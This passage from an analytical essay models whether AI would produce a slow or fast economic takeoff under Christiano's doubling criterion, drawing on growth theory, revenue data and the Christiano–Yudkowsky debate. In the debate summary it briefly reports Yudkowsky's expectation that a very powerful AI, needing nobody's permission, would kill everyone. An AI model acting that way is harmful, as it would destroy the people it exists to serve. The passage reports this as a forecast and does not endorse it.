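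Even an economy that only just passes the test would grow very quickly by today's standards. With B at 2, output grows by 11%, 14%, 20% and 32% in the four years before the year in which it doubles. With B at 3, it grows by 7%, 10%, 14% and 23%. The first case counts as slow and the second as fast, but people living through them might not notice much difference until the last year or two.

A value of B above 2 is hard to reconcile with the past. Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay from a contest on forecasting AI progress, supposes that the world economy was growing at 0.1% a year in 1 CE. If growth were hyperbolic, output would become infinite 1,000/B years later. That would be around the year 500 if B were 2, and around 2000 if B were 0.5.

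But this is a reason to expect a pass only if AI leaves the economy on its old growth curve. AI could also change the growth equation's second constant, which sets the overall speed of growth. Using rough figures for AI revenue and investment in 2021, the Metaculus essay estimates this constant at about 3 for AI, compared with 0.05 for human civilisation. If AI that could replace human researchers suddenly appeared, and the whole world economy went into improving it, output would double in about 70 days. An economy that had been growing at 3% would then fail the test, even with B still at 0.5. The essay treats this speed as an upper bound, because redirecting the whole economy to one task would drive up the price of everything the task needs.

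The essay also models a gradual transition, in which AI increasingly takes over the work of improving AI. Some of the simulations pass Christiano's test and others fail. They pass the eight-before-two version more often than the four-before-one version, and the essay's final forecasts are 75% and 50%, respectively. The difference presumably arises because the acceleration becomes steeper as AI takes over more tasks. So the value of B determines the result on a fixed hyperbola, but in a changing economy the speed of the change matters at least as much.

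### Whether output has ever jumped like this before

AI Impacts looked for past failures of the general test. It took Wikipedia's estimates of world output, which come mostly from DeLong, and calculated for each date how long the latest doubling had taken. It then checked whether, before that doubling began, output had ever doubled in four times as long or less.

AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and apparently had not previously doubled in as little as 24,000 years. The records are too sparse to be certain of this older case, but at the pace of the preceding 15,000 years, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. The older case appears to coincide with the beginning of farming, around 9000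 BC.

The period after 1300 was almost a third exception. Output doubled over the next 300 years but had not doubled over the previous 1,200. The test was already satisfied, however, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. The acceleration was also partly a recovery from a fall of about a fifth between 1100 and 1300. Output did not reach twice its 1100 level until the early seventeenth century.

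The industrial revolution passes this test. In DeLong's figures, the doubling of output that ended in 1850 took about 48 years, and the one before it, which ended in 1800, took about 133 years, less than three times as long. This agrees with Hanson's finding that industry took over gradually, whereas farming replaced hunting abruptly. But Hanson also relied mainly on DeLong's data, so the agreement adds little evidence.

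The evidence for the two exceptions is poor because the population figures are especially doubtful around that time. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, notes that long-run population estimates mostly agree, except around 5000 BC, where one source gives a figure about eight times as high as the others. Multiplying DeLong's output for 5000 BC by eight would make it higher than his figure for 2000 BC, so output could not have doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC as the table suggests. The jump would instead move to the period between 8000 and 5000 BC, when output would have grown more than ninefold.

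There may have been a fast takeoff in the past, though nobody can date it, and one later transition was slow by the same standard. This is too little evidence to estimate the probability that the next transition will be fast.

Growth from decades ago can also determine whether a transition passes the test. In the figures AI Impacts used, world output doubled in about 13 years up to 1975. Because of that doubling, if the economy jumped tomorrow from 3% growth to doubling every four years, it would still pass the sixteen-before-four version of the test. The four-before-one and eight-before-two versions are still undecided because world output has never doubled in eight years or less.

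### Whether weaker AI would raise output first

Christiano expected a four-year doubling of economic output before a one-year doubling, mainly because slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly less capable one, which should have almost as large an effect on the economy. If AI can eventually double output in a year, earlier AI should have been able to double it in four.

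There is some evidence that technology usually develops gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looked for single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and had verified only about five. It also answers the argument that AI is special because developers can copy it cheaply once they have built it. A new audio player is just as easy to copy, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so copying doesn't cause a sudden jump.

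However, AI could improve steadily on every measure and the criterion could still fail, if the economy went from 3% growth to a one-year doubling in three years. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the earlier systems arriving early enough, and spreading widely enough, for output to double before the later ones replace them.

Yudkowsky disputed this step in a 2021 debate with Christiano. He accepted that there is always some precursor, but thought it could come only hours before the technology itself, or have almost no economic effect. The day before the first nuclear reactor ran, for example, physicists had a pile that nearly worked but produced no useful power. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

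Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a small change could produce a large ability. He said AI companies will constantly look for useful abilities and sell each improvement as they find it. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they lack general intelligence, and that humans acquired many abilities together. He thought AI might also acquire many abilities together.

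They disagreed about investment for similar reasons. Yudkowsky's favourite recent example of a sudden advance was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players at Go. Christiano thought such leaps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where few people have spent much money, and expected them to become rarer once companies were investing trillions of dollars in AI. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might come from an unusual project outside the main investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

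Yudkowsky also argued that regulation would keep early AI from adding much to measured output. He said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so a better design program would hardly help. AI could become able to drive cars years before governments allowed it on the road, and building houses is often illegal whatever technology the builder uses. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until a very powerful AI, which would need nobody's permission, killed everyone. If the AI's own activities afterwards counted as output, he was willing to predict that the first one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it.

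Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things like factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips. He also expected the delay between invention and use to shrink gradually as AI improved. But he conceded that a fast takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started doing so.

Astral Codex Ten sides with Christiano in expecting AI's abilities to develop gradually, because a long useless stretch followed by a sudden leap is a more specific prediction and needs more evidence. That seems right, but the argument about regulation still applies if progress is gradual. Slow adoption reduces output in the years before decisive AI arrives, but it doesn't delay that AI if its developers can build it inside their own laboratories. Whether the four-year doubling comes first then depends on how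 many years of useful AI precede the decisive kind, and on how much of the economy can use it in that time.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, and said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. But Yudkowsky would win such a bet only when the world ended, so he could not collect his winnings. Both views allowed for years of ordinary growth first, so growth of about 3% in 2025 and 2026 does not favour either.

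Christiano, who proposed the criterion, originally put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, then raised it to 40–50% in a later reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a slow takeoff a 69% chance after the 2021 debate, about four percentage points lower than before it.

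## How fast AI's share of output can grow

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires useful AI to spread through the economy for long enough to double output. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might not have that long, even if the technology improves steadily. It divides the economy into a part that runs on AI and a part that runs on everything else. If the AI part grows quickly from a tiny base, it hardly changes the total until AI is about to become transformative, so output looks almost flat until it shoots up. The post describes a plausible curve with a four-year doubling before the jump as hard to draw.

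Christiano answered with a small calculation. Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that total output is just human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier AI produced almost nothing, so its rise to equality with people has already roughly doubled the economy. Any growth in human output over those years takes the total past double. On this model, Christiano wrote, the question is roughly whether AI output grows by more or less than threefold a year. (The reply calls it the "perfect complements model", which must be a slip, since adding the two outputs together treats AI and people as perfect substitutes.)

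### The threefold threshold

Let H be human output and A be AI output, both in dollars a year, and let A multiply by m every year. If H stays flat, a one-year doubling begins when output a year from now will be twice what it is today:

H + m × A = 2 × (H + A).

Solving for A gives

A = H / (m − 2).

There is no solution if m is 2 or less, because a total cannot double in a year when one part at most doubles and the other does not grow. This rules out a path that a later comment in the same thread called plausible, in which the value of AI doubles each year and world output grows from $100 trillion to $200 trillion during 2033.

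Four years before the one-year doubling, AI output was smaller by a factor of m⁴. Over those four years, total output therefore grew by a factor of

(H + A) / (H + A/m⁴) = (m − 1) × m⁴ / ((m − 2) × m⁴ + 1).

The economy meets Christiano's criterion if this is at least 2.

| Yearly multiple of AI output (m) | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, with H flat | Growth over the previous four years, with H flat | The same, with H growing 3% a year |
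|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Twice human output | 2.85-fold | 3.13-fold |
| 3 | Equal to human output | 1.98-fold | 2.19-fold |
| 4 | Half of human output | 1.50-fold | 1.67-fold |
| 10 | An eighth of human output | 1.13-fold | 1.26-fold |

The economy passes comfortably at 2.5 and fails at 4. At 3, the result depends on how fast human output grows, because the break-even is 2.97 if human output is flat and about 3.2 if it grows by 3% a year.

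The threshold is close to 3 because, at these growth rates, AI output is negligible four years before it catches up with human output, so the economy completes its first four-year doubling at about the time AI catches up. The one-year doubling begins before that point if m is above 3 and after it if m is below 3. With m at 2.5, the four-year doubling finishes only about eight months before the one-year doubling starts.

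As with hyperbolic growth, narrowly passing the test would feel much like narrowly failing it. If AI output triples each year (m = 3) and human output stays flat, the economy grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the year in which it doubles. If m is 4, it grows by 1%, 2%, 9% and 33%. AI's share of output rises very quickly around this time, going from 10% to 90% in exactly four years when m is 3.

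In this model, the eight-before-two test is much harder to pass than the four-before-one test, whereas on a hyperbola any path that passes the four-before-one test also passes the eight-before-two test. An eight-year doubling still requires AI output to come close to human output, but a two-year doubling begins as soon as A reaches H / (m² − 2). The break-even multiple therefore falls to about 1.7 if human output is flat, or 1.9 if it grows by 3% a year. If AI output multiplied by 2.5 every year, the economy would have a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling, but no eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

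In practice m will change over time, and its value in the last few years before the first one-year doubling matters most. Suppose AI output doubles every year until it is a tenth of human output, and then starts to grow fivefold a year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins about nine months after the change, when AI produces a third as much as people do. Total output has grown by only about 32% in the four years before that doubling begins. The earlier, slower growth in AI output has almost no effect on this figure, because AI was then too small a part of the economy to add much to total output.

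In an extreme case, a sector doubles every two weeks, as in the next of Hanson's growth modes. That is 26 doublings a year, so m is about 67 million. If the rest of the world economy produces $118 trillion a year, the first one-year doubling begins when the sector produces less than $2 million a year. The sector's contribution to growth over the previous four years is too small to measure. It later takes only about three months to grow from a tenth of world output to nine-tenths. There is no intermediate phase unless the sector first spends some years growing far more slowly, or something else in the economy holds it back.

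### When AI and people need each other

Perfect substitution is a strong assumption. An AI system that writes computer code is worth more to a company whose staff can decide what to build and check the result, and the staff are worth more with the system than without it. Economists call such inputs complements. A standard way to represent this is

Y = H^(1−β) × A^β,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on AI. In competitive markets it is also the share of income that goes to AI and its owners.

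If H is flat and A multiplies by m every year, output multiplies by m^β. It therefore doubles every T years when

β = ln 2 / (T × ln m).

If AI output triples every year (m = 3), total output doubles every four years when β is about 0.16 and every year when β is about 0.63. When β is 0.05, the economy grows by less than 6% a year.

If β stays constant, growth doesn't accelerate, however large A becomes. Growth accelerates only if β rises as AI becomes useful for more kinds of work, and the speed of that rise determines how long the intermediate phase lasts. An economy in which β rises steadily from zero passes Christiano's test if β takes about three years or more to reach 0.63. This counts only the growth of A. A change in β can also raise or lower output directly, depending on how A and H are measured. With perfect substitutes and the same tripling, AI's share of output rises from 16% to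 63% in two years. Complementarity allows AI output to grow quickly without AI's share growing as quickly, so even a very fast technology can produce an intermediate phase.

There are cases between these two. The CES function that Hanson used to join growth modes also works for people and AI:

Y = (H^a + A^a)^(1/a).

When *a* is 0.5 instead of 1, people and AI that could each produce one unit alone produce four units together. The same steps then give a threshold of 5.6, compared with about 3 for the simple sum. With this degree of complementarity, AI output could grow fivefold a year and the economy would still double over four years before it first doubled in one.

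### Christiano's revised odds

In the same reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano revised his probability of failing the criterion to 40–50%. He thought AI output was already growing by more than threefold a year, which would count as a fast takeoff in the simple model. He now put nearly all of his probability of failure on outcomes close to the boundary. His probability of more abrupt scenarios, in which AI seems to arrive by "teleportation", had fallen below 10%, depending on the exact definition.

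He gave several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the simple model implies. The first was complementarity, and he wrote that even modest amounts of it would make a large difference. One kind comes from what he called horizon length. AI may be able to do tasks that take hours well before it can run projects that take months, which leaves people to plan the projects and put the pieces together. He put perhaps a 30% chance on this kind alone being enough to produce a clearly slow takeoff.

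Another reason is that AI needs capital, which grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. Doubling the number of researchers would not double the rate of progress, because better AI also depends on new computers and large experiments, and because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Part of the rapid growth at the time also came from rising investment, and companies cannot keep multiplying their spending once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

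Christiano also described two effects that could make takeoff faster. First, only a small minority of people work on AI research, but AI companies might put half of their AI systems on it. Progress could then speed up when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. In the two-part model, m would rise while A was still small compared with H, and earlier growth doesn't help in that case. Second, adding more AI systems currently yields little extra value, but should eventually yield at least as much as adding more workers. The economic value of AI could then accelerate even if the technology kept improving at the same pace.

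AI research might make up so much of AI's work that whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow could depend on how one values that research. Christiano thought it fairly likely that some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. To test his prediction fairly, he suggested valuing human thinking equally in every field.

One commenter in the thread disagreed about complementarity, arguing that it is low enough to ignore. Their reason was Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes

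1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The commenter said that they would expect a slow takeoff if they changed their mind about this.

Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as people. Giving it half of a job makes the whole job about twice as fast, giving it 90% makes the job about nine times as fast, and giving it 99% makes the job about 50 times as fast. Handing over the last 1% doubles the speed to 100 times. The commenter did not spell out the argument, but it is presumably that people slow an AI system so much that most of the benefit arrives only when they leave the process.

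That is true of the absolute gains, but Christiano's criterion counts doublings, and the first one comes when AI has taken over only half the work. An economy that went from no automation to half automation within four years would nearly double its output if the people whose time AI saved did something equally useful with it. Amdahl's law is therefore compatible with a four-year doubling before full automation. A fast takeoff requires a further assumption, such as that companies gain little from AI until it can do a whole job, or that going from half to full automation takes very little time. Christiano accepted that full automation might have large advantages of its own, but thought some complementarity was certain because there is an enormous amount of it today.

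### Comparing the threshold with AI companies' revenue

Nobody measures A directly, so people often look at AI companies' revenue instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to about 4.7-fold a year, which is still well above the threshold.

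One company can grow partly by taking customers from its competitors. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, while OpenAI's rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Customers switching between the two companies don't inflate their combined revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that combined revenue reached an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

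| Revenue | Period | Growth as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2024 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | January to August 2026 | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | About 35 |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.9 |

If AI output multiplied by 4.7 every year and simply added to human output, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced 37% as much as people. The economy would have grown by 37% over the previous four years, or by 53% if human output grew by 3% a year. Both figures are well short of the four-year doubling needed to pass the test.

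The starting level matters too. You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the generative AI market, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. They calculate that at threefold growth a year, AI revenue would take about six years to match the current world economy, though they call this a very naive extrapolation. If A is measured by revenue and starts at this level, a constant multiple low enough to pass the test would not produce a one-year doubling before about 2032. At 4.7-fold growth, the one-year doubling would begin in early 2030. People who expect AI to transform the economy within three or four years should therefore expect the criterion to fail, unless AI output grows very fast at first and then slows as it approaches human output.

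But revenue is a poor stand-in for A. It is larger than value added, since Anthropic's $17.5 billion of operating expenses in the third quarter included expensive computing power rented on short contracts. AI companies also record revenue differently. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives from the platform.

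Falling prices cause the opposite problem, because AI can do more work without bringing in more revenue. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, or 5.3-fold at an annual rate. That figure still leaves out the work that AI does inside AI companies, which nobody buys. If AI research becomes a large part of what AI does, as Christiano expected, revenue could leave out much of the most important growth.

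Sales of AI also don't necessarily add to total output. In the two-part model, H stays flat or grows while A rises, which requires that people whose work AI takes over find other work that is just as productive. If a company spends $1 million on AI to replace $1 million of work, and the former employees remain idle, AI revenue rises but total output does not. But a programmer who uses a $200 subscription to do an extra $2,000 worth of work adds far more to output than the $200 the AI company receives.

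Complementarity makes the comparison harder still. In the CES example with a at 0.5, AI's income grows roughly with the square root of A while AI is a small part of the economy. If AI output grew by the break-even multiple of 5.6 a year, AI's income would grow by a multiple of only about 2.4. So this form of complementarity raises the threshold for AI output but lowers the threshold for income from 3.0 to 2.4. Rapid revenue growth would be a stronger sign of a coming fast takeoff, because AI output would be growing even faster. The simple argument from complementarity works only if we know how fast A is growing, and we can't learn that from revenue.

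The main difficulty is that growth today may be a bad guide to growth when AI is a large part of the economy. The surge in 2026 may reflect AI coding tools becoming good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025 (You and Bye). OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, but only threefold in 2024. Technology companies' growth normally slows as they approach the size of the largest firms, and growth within 2026 may already be slowing.

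The companies have found their own growth hard to predict. Epoch AI, the research group that published You and Bye's analysis, cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold or less. Anthropic passed fourfold well before the end of the year. Its revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to documents described by Fortune (2026), and more than 3.5 times that in the third.

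Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI. Current revenue is still in that lower range, so it would have to keep growing for several more years to settle the question in favour of a slow takeoff, and its growth would also have to slow at the right time. If AI output reached $10 trillion a year and then doubled annually, it would take between three and four years to match today's world economy. In that case, total output would take about four years to double, with no one-year doubling unless AI growth sped up again.

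## What would make output double faster

The growth rate of AI output in the two-part model was an assumption. Economists use growth theory to try to explain where such growth would come from. AI could replace workers with machines, let machines build more machines without human help, or speed up research. Each would shorten the doubling time by a different amount. Economists who doubt all three usually point to tasks that only people can do.

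### Replacing workers with machines

Let K be the value of an economy's capital, meaning its buildings, machines and computers, and let Y be its yearly output. The economy invests a share s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, so

dK/dt = s × Y − δ × K.

Write v for K / Y, the capital behind each dollar of yearly output. Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital:

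g = s / v − δ.

If v stays the same, output grows at this rate too.

Today v rises when investment rises, because machines need people to run them. A second excavator adds little for a builder with one driver. As v rises, growth slows until capital grows only as fast as the number and productivity of workers allow. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts a model of the US economy with a saving rate of 20%, capital worth 2.5 years of output and depreciation of 5%, for which the formula gives growth of 3%.

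If machines could do every job, a shortage of workers would no longer limit the gains from extra capital, and an economy that saved more could grow faster indefinitely. But the gain might be modest. With a saving rate (s) of 30%, a capital-output ratio (v) of 3 and depreciation (δ) of 5% a year, output grows by 5% a year and takes about 14 years to double. With s and δ unchanged, doubling in four years needs a v of about 1.3, and doubling in one year needs about 0.4. Saving more can't fully make up for a high v. With v at 3, even an economy that invested all its output would take 2.4 years to double.

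Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the theory, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. By the formula above, that requires machines cheap enough to lower v, or a great deal more saving. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap AI workers would have to be. In their model, output depends on workers (with a weight of 0.7) and other capital (0.3), and the economy can buy more of both. If the hardware for one AI worker costs c dollars, growth exceeds 30% a year when

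c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7).

They put c at about $15,000, the cost of enough hardware to match a rough estimate of the human brain's computing speed. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough. The same model gives a doubling time for any price. The figures below use a saving rate of 30% and depreciation of 5%.

| Hardware cost of one AI worker | Capital per dollar of yearly output (v) | Doubling time |
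|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 17 years |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 4.8 years |
| $15,000 | 0.67 | 1.7 years |
| $5,000 | 0.31 | 9 months |

The doubling time is four years when the price is about $41,000 and one year when it is about $7,300. If the price took at least four years to fall between these levels, output would at least double during that time, and the economy would have an intermediate phase.

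Hanson built a model like this in 2001, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. In it, machine intelligence is expensive at first and does only the jobs where its advantage over people is greatest. As computers get cheaper, it takes over most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40%, and the doubling time falls from 16 years to two. Output never doubles within one year, so Christiano's criterion doesn't apply. At Hanson's rate of improvement, the price of an AI worker would take just over five years to fall from $41,000 to $7,300.

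The model would skip the intermediate phase if software that could replace any worker appeared suddenly, when the hardware for each AI worker already cost $15,000. Doubling US output without adding any other capital would take about 280 million AI workers. Their hardware would cost $4.2 trillion, only 6% of the $70 trillion that Erdil and Besiroglu give as the value of the US capital stock. In practice, orders on that scale would push up the price of chips until manufacturers had built many more factories, so growth would depend on how fast they could build them.

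### Machines that build machines

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research would probably also lead to explosive industrial growth, because robots and factories can make more robots and factories. Suppose a group of automated factories could build a complete copy of itself in two years. If 75% of its production went into new factories and the rest to consumers, the group would be 1.75 times as large after two years and would double in about 2.5 years. If only 30% went into new factories, doubling would take over five years.

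Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly real industry could copy itself. The estimate uses the BEA's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 US industries bought from the others in 2017, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder adds the robots and chips that would replace the workers, then calculates how fast the whole economy could expand if it reinvested everything it made. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

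The estimated doubling time is about one year. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes it, because they are a small part of total output. Allowing for construction time lengthens it, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

In the earlier formula, these results correspond to a v of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, less than half the value in the 14-year example. An economy growing as fast as it can makes mostly machinery, materials and energy, and few consumer goods and services. With the same v but a saving rate of 30%, it would take three to four years to double. The one-year figure therefore depends on a very high saving rate as well as a low v. Binder expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of what their machines produce. That is plausible for governments in an arms race, but less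 obvious for a population that has just become much richer.

The calculation also assumes that the robots are already there. A longer series by Binder, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models how an autonomous sector would grow from nothing. The existing economy, with output Y, gives it a fraction f of that output every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If its capital grows at rate g on its own, then after t years it has

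K = (f × Y / g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. That requires capital of v × Y, which the sector reaches at

t = ln(1 + g × v / f) / g.

If the sector doubles every year, v is 3, and investors put in 5% of output, the first doubling of the whole economy takes 5.4 years. Quadrupling the investment to 20% shortens this by only about two years, to 3.5.

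This path has an intermediate phase, but output never doubles within one year. Nor does it in the two-part model when AI output only doubles each year. But the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and better production methods, and its central estimate is that the economy could double in four to eight months. The threefold threshold corresponds to a doubling about every 7.6 months, so most of that range would be a fast takeoff.

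Some parts of the economy would grow more slowly than average. Electricity generation is already large and needs a lot of capital. In Binder's simulation of the build-out, it doubles in about four years and again in another two. Each sector has a payback time, which is the time it takes to repay the capital it uses. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the sector with the longest payback time limits the growth of the whole economy.

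Raw materials would last for some time. Binder thinks the economy could grow severalfold before cheap oil ran out, and that coal and gas would last much longer, though their effect on the climate would limit their use. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead would take closer to two years than one to double. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would look for substitutes long before costs rose that far, but input-output tables can't show how easily they would find them, because the tables record only how industries made things in a particular year.

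### Faster research

Economists usually model research with an idea production function. If Q is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort, then

dQ/dt = k × R^λ × Q^(1−b),

where k is a constant. The power λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The power b is positive, because the easiest ideas come first and later ones are harder to find. Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of technology, k × R^λ / Q^b. If research effort stays constant, this rate falls as technology improves. Steady progress therefore requires research effort to grow b/λ times as fast as technology. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of 0.32 for λ/b in the US economy, which means that research effort must grow by about 3% a year to raise productivity by 1% a year.

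AI could supply that effort. Suppose AI does all AI research and Q measures how efficiently the software uses computers. The amount of research is then C × Q, where C is the available computing power, and the equation becomes

dQ/dt = k × C^λ × Q^(1+λ−b).

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with B equal to λ − b. Progress accelerates whenever λ/b is above 1, even if nobody builds another computer. The ratio is far below 1 for the whole economy, but software may be different.

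Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the equivalent ratio for software efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The model also requires AI to learn to do new kinds of research quickly enough. The estimate for this second condition is 3.45, and the threshold for both is 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Even if 1.07 is right, acceleration would be gentle, since doubling all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5%. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% for one in which AI helps to make more of them.

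Those odds concern progress in AI. For output, what matters is that a richer economy can afford both more machines and more research. Suppose doubling all capital, AI workers included, multiplies output by 2^θ. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic if

λ/b + θ > 1.

With λ/b at 0.32, θ only has to exceed 0.68 for each doubling to be faster than the last. If a second copy of every factory, robot and AI worker would produce as much as the first, θ is 1, so the economy easily meets this condition even though ideas are hard to find. If λ is also 1, B is about 0.24 and each doubling takes about 85% as long as the one before. Growth would therefore pass slowly through an intermediate phase, unless full automation began with a large jump in the growth rate.

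Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to many connected sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if this feedback and the extra research that higher output pays for together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, the model reaches a singularity within six years even though AI does only 5% of the work outside software research, which it fully automates. If output followed a single hyperbola from 3% growth to infinity in six years, B would be about 5.6, far above the limit of 2 for passing Christiano's test. The simulated path is more complicated, but it probably leaves too little time for a four-year doubling.

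In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers the equation dQ/dt = Q × log Q, in which the growth rate of technology (Q) increases exponentially but technology never becomes infinite. If output grew this way, the economy would pass Christiano's test as long as its growth rate took more than about 13 months to double. Ord argues that a singularity also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. Designing and training a new AI system takes time, so acceleration would probably end when developers could no longer shorten that process.

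*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more simply that total research effort should surge when AI's share becomes comparable to ours. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the thinking done by people. The paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. US productivity has grown by about 1.2% a year since 1950, so a century of growth at that rate would multiply it by 3.3. If that growth took ten years, productivity would double every 5.8 years. Investment in new machinery would raise output further, but with a delay, so even this scenario might not produce a four-year doubling for some time.

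### Tasks that only people can do

In 2019 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that explosive growth is possible if AI automates all of production and research, but that a few tasks that resist automation can keep growth slow even when machines do nearly everything else. For example, computers can perform huge calculations almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

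Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". Their model combines tasks with the same CES function as before, but with a negative power, *a*. This makes every task essential, and total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task. With a positive power, enough of one input could make up for having none of another. The power is *a* = (σ − 1) / σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. They set σ at 0.3, which makes *a* about −2.3.

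Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction p of spending, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would raise output by about 1%, or 2% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.5. All the paid work that people could do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third of GDP, and doing it with infinite productivity would raise output by 18%.

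These figures are low partly because the displaced workers do nothing else. If everyone who now does cognitive work for pay moved into the remaining jobs and was equally productive there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%, which is still less than one doubling. With bottlenecks this strong, AI that can only do office work could not produce even a four-year doubling unless it also sped up research or robotics.

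The size of the gain depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, infinite productivity in the same third of the economy more than triples output, even if the displaced workers stay idle. If this increase takes ten years, output doubles in less than six years, and if it takes six years, output doubles within four.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, using a model in which higher output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. The model starts from a history of automation since 1950, in which the share of tasks that machines did in American private business rose from a third to 81%. In one version, machines keep improving at their past average rate, and growth is only 2.5% a year in 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income in that version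 becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The faster path looks much like a hyperbola with B at about 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate from economic history. On such a curve, the first four-year doubling of output would begin in about 2047 and the first one-year doubling in about 2057. The slower path also speeds up eventually. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth settles at about 19% a year in the very long run. Output would then keep doubling roughly every four years, without ever reaching a one-year doubling.

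The historical figures behind these simulations are fragile. The economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines performed in each decade, and they call this a "heroic measurement". From its answers they calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

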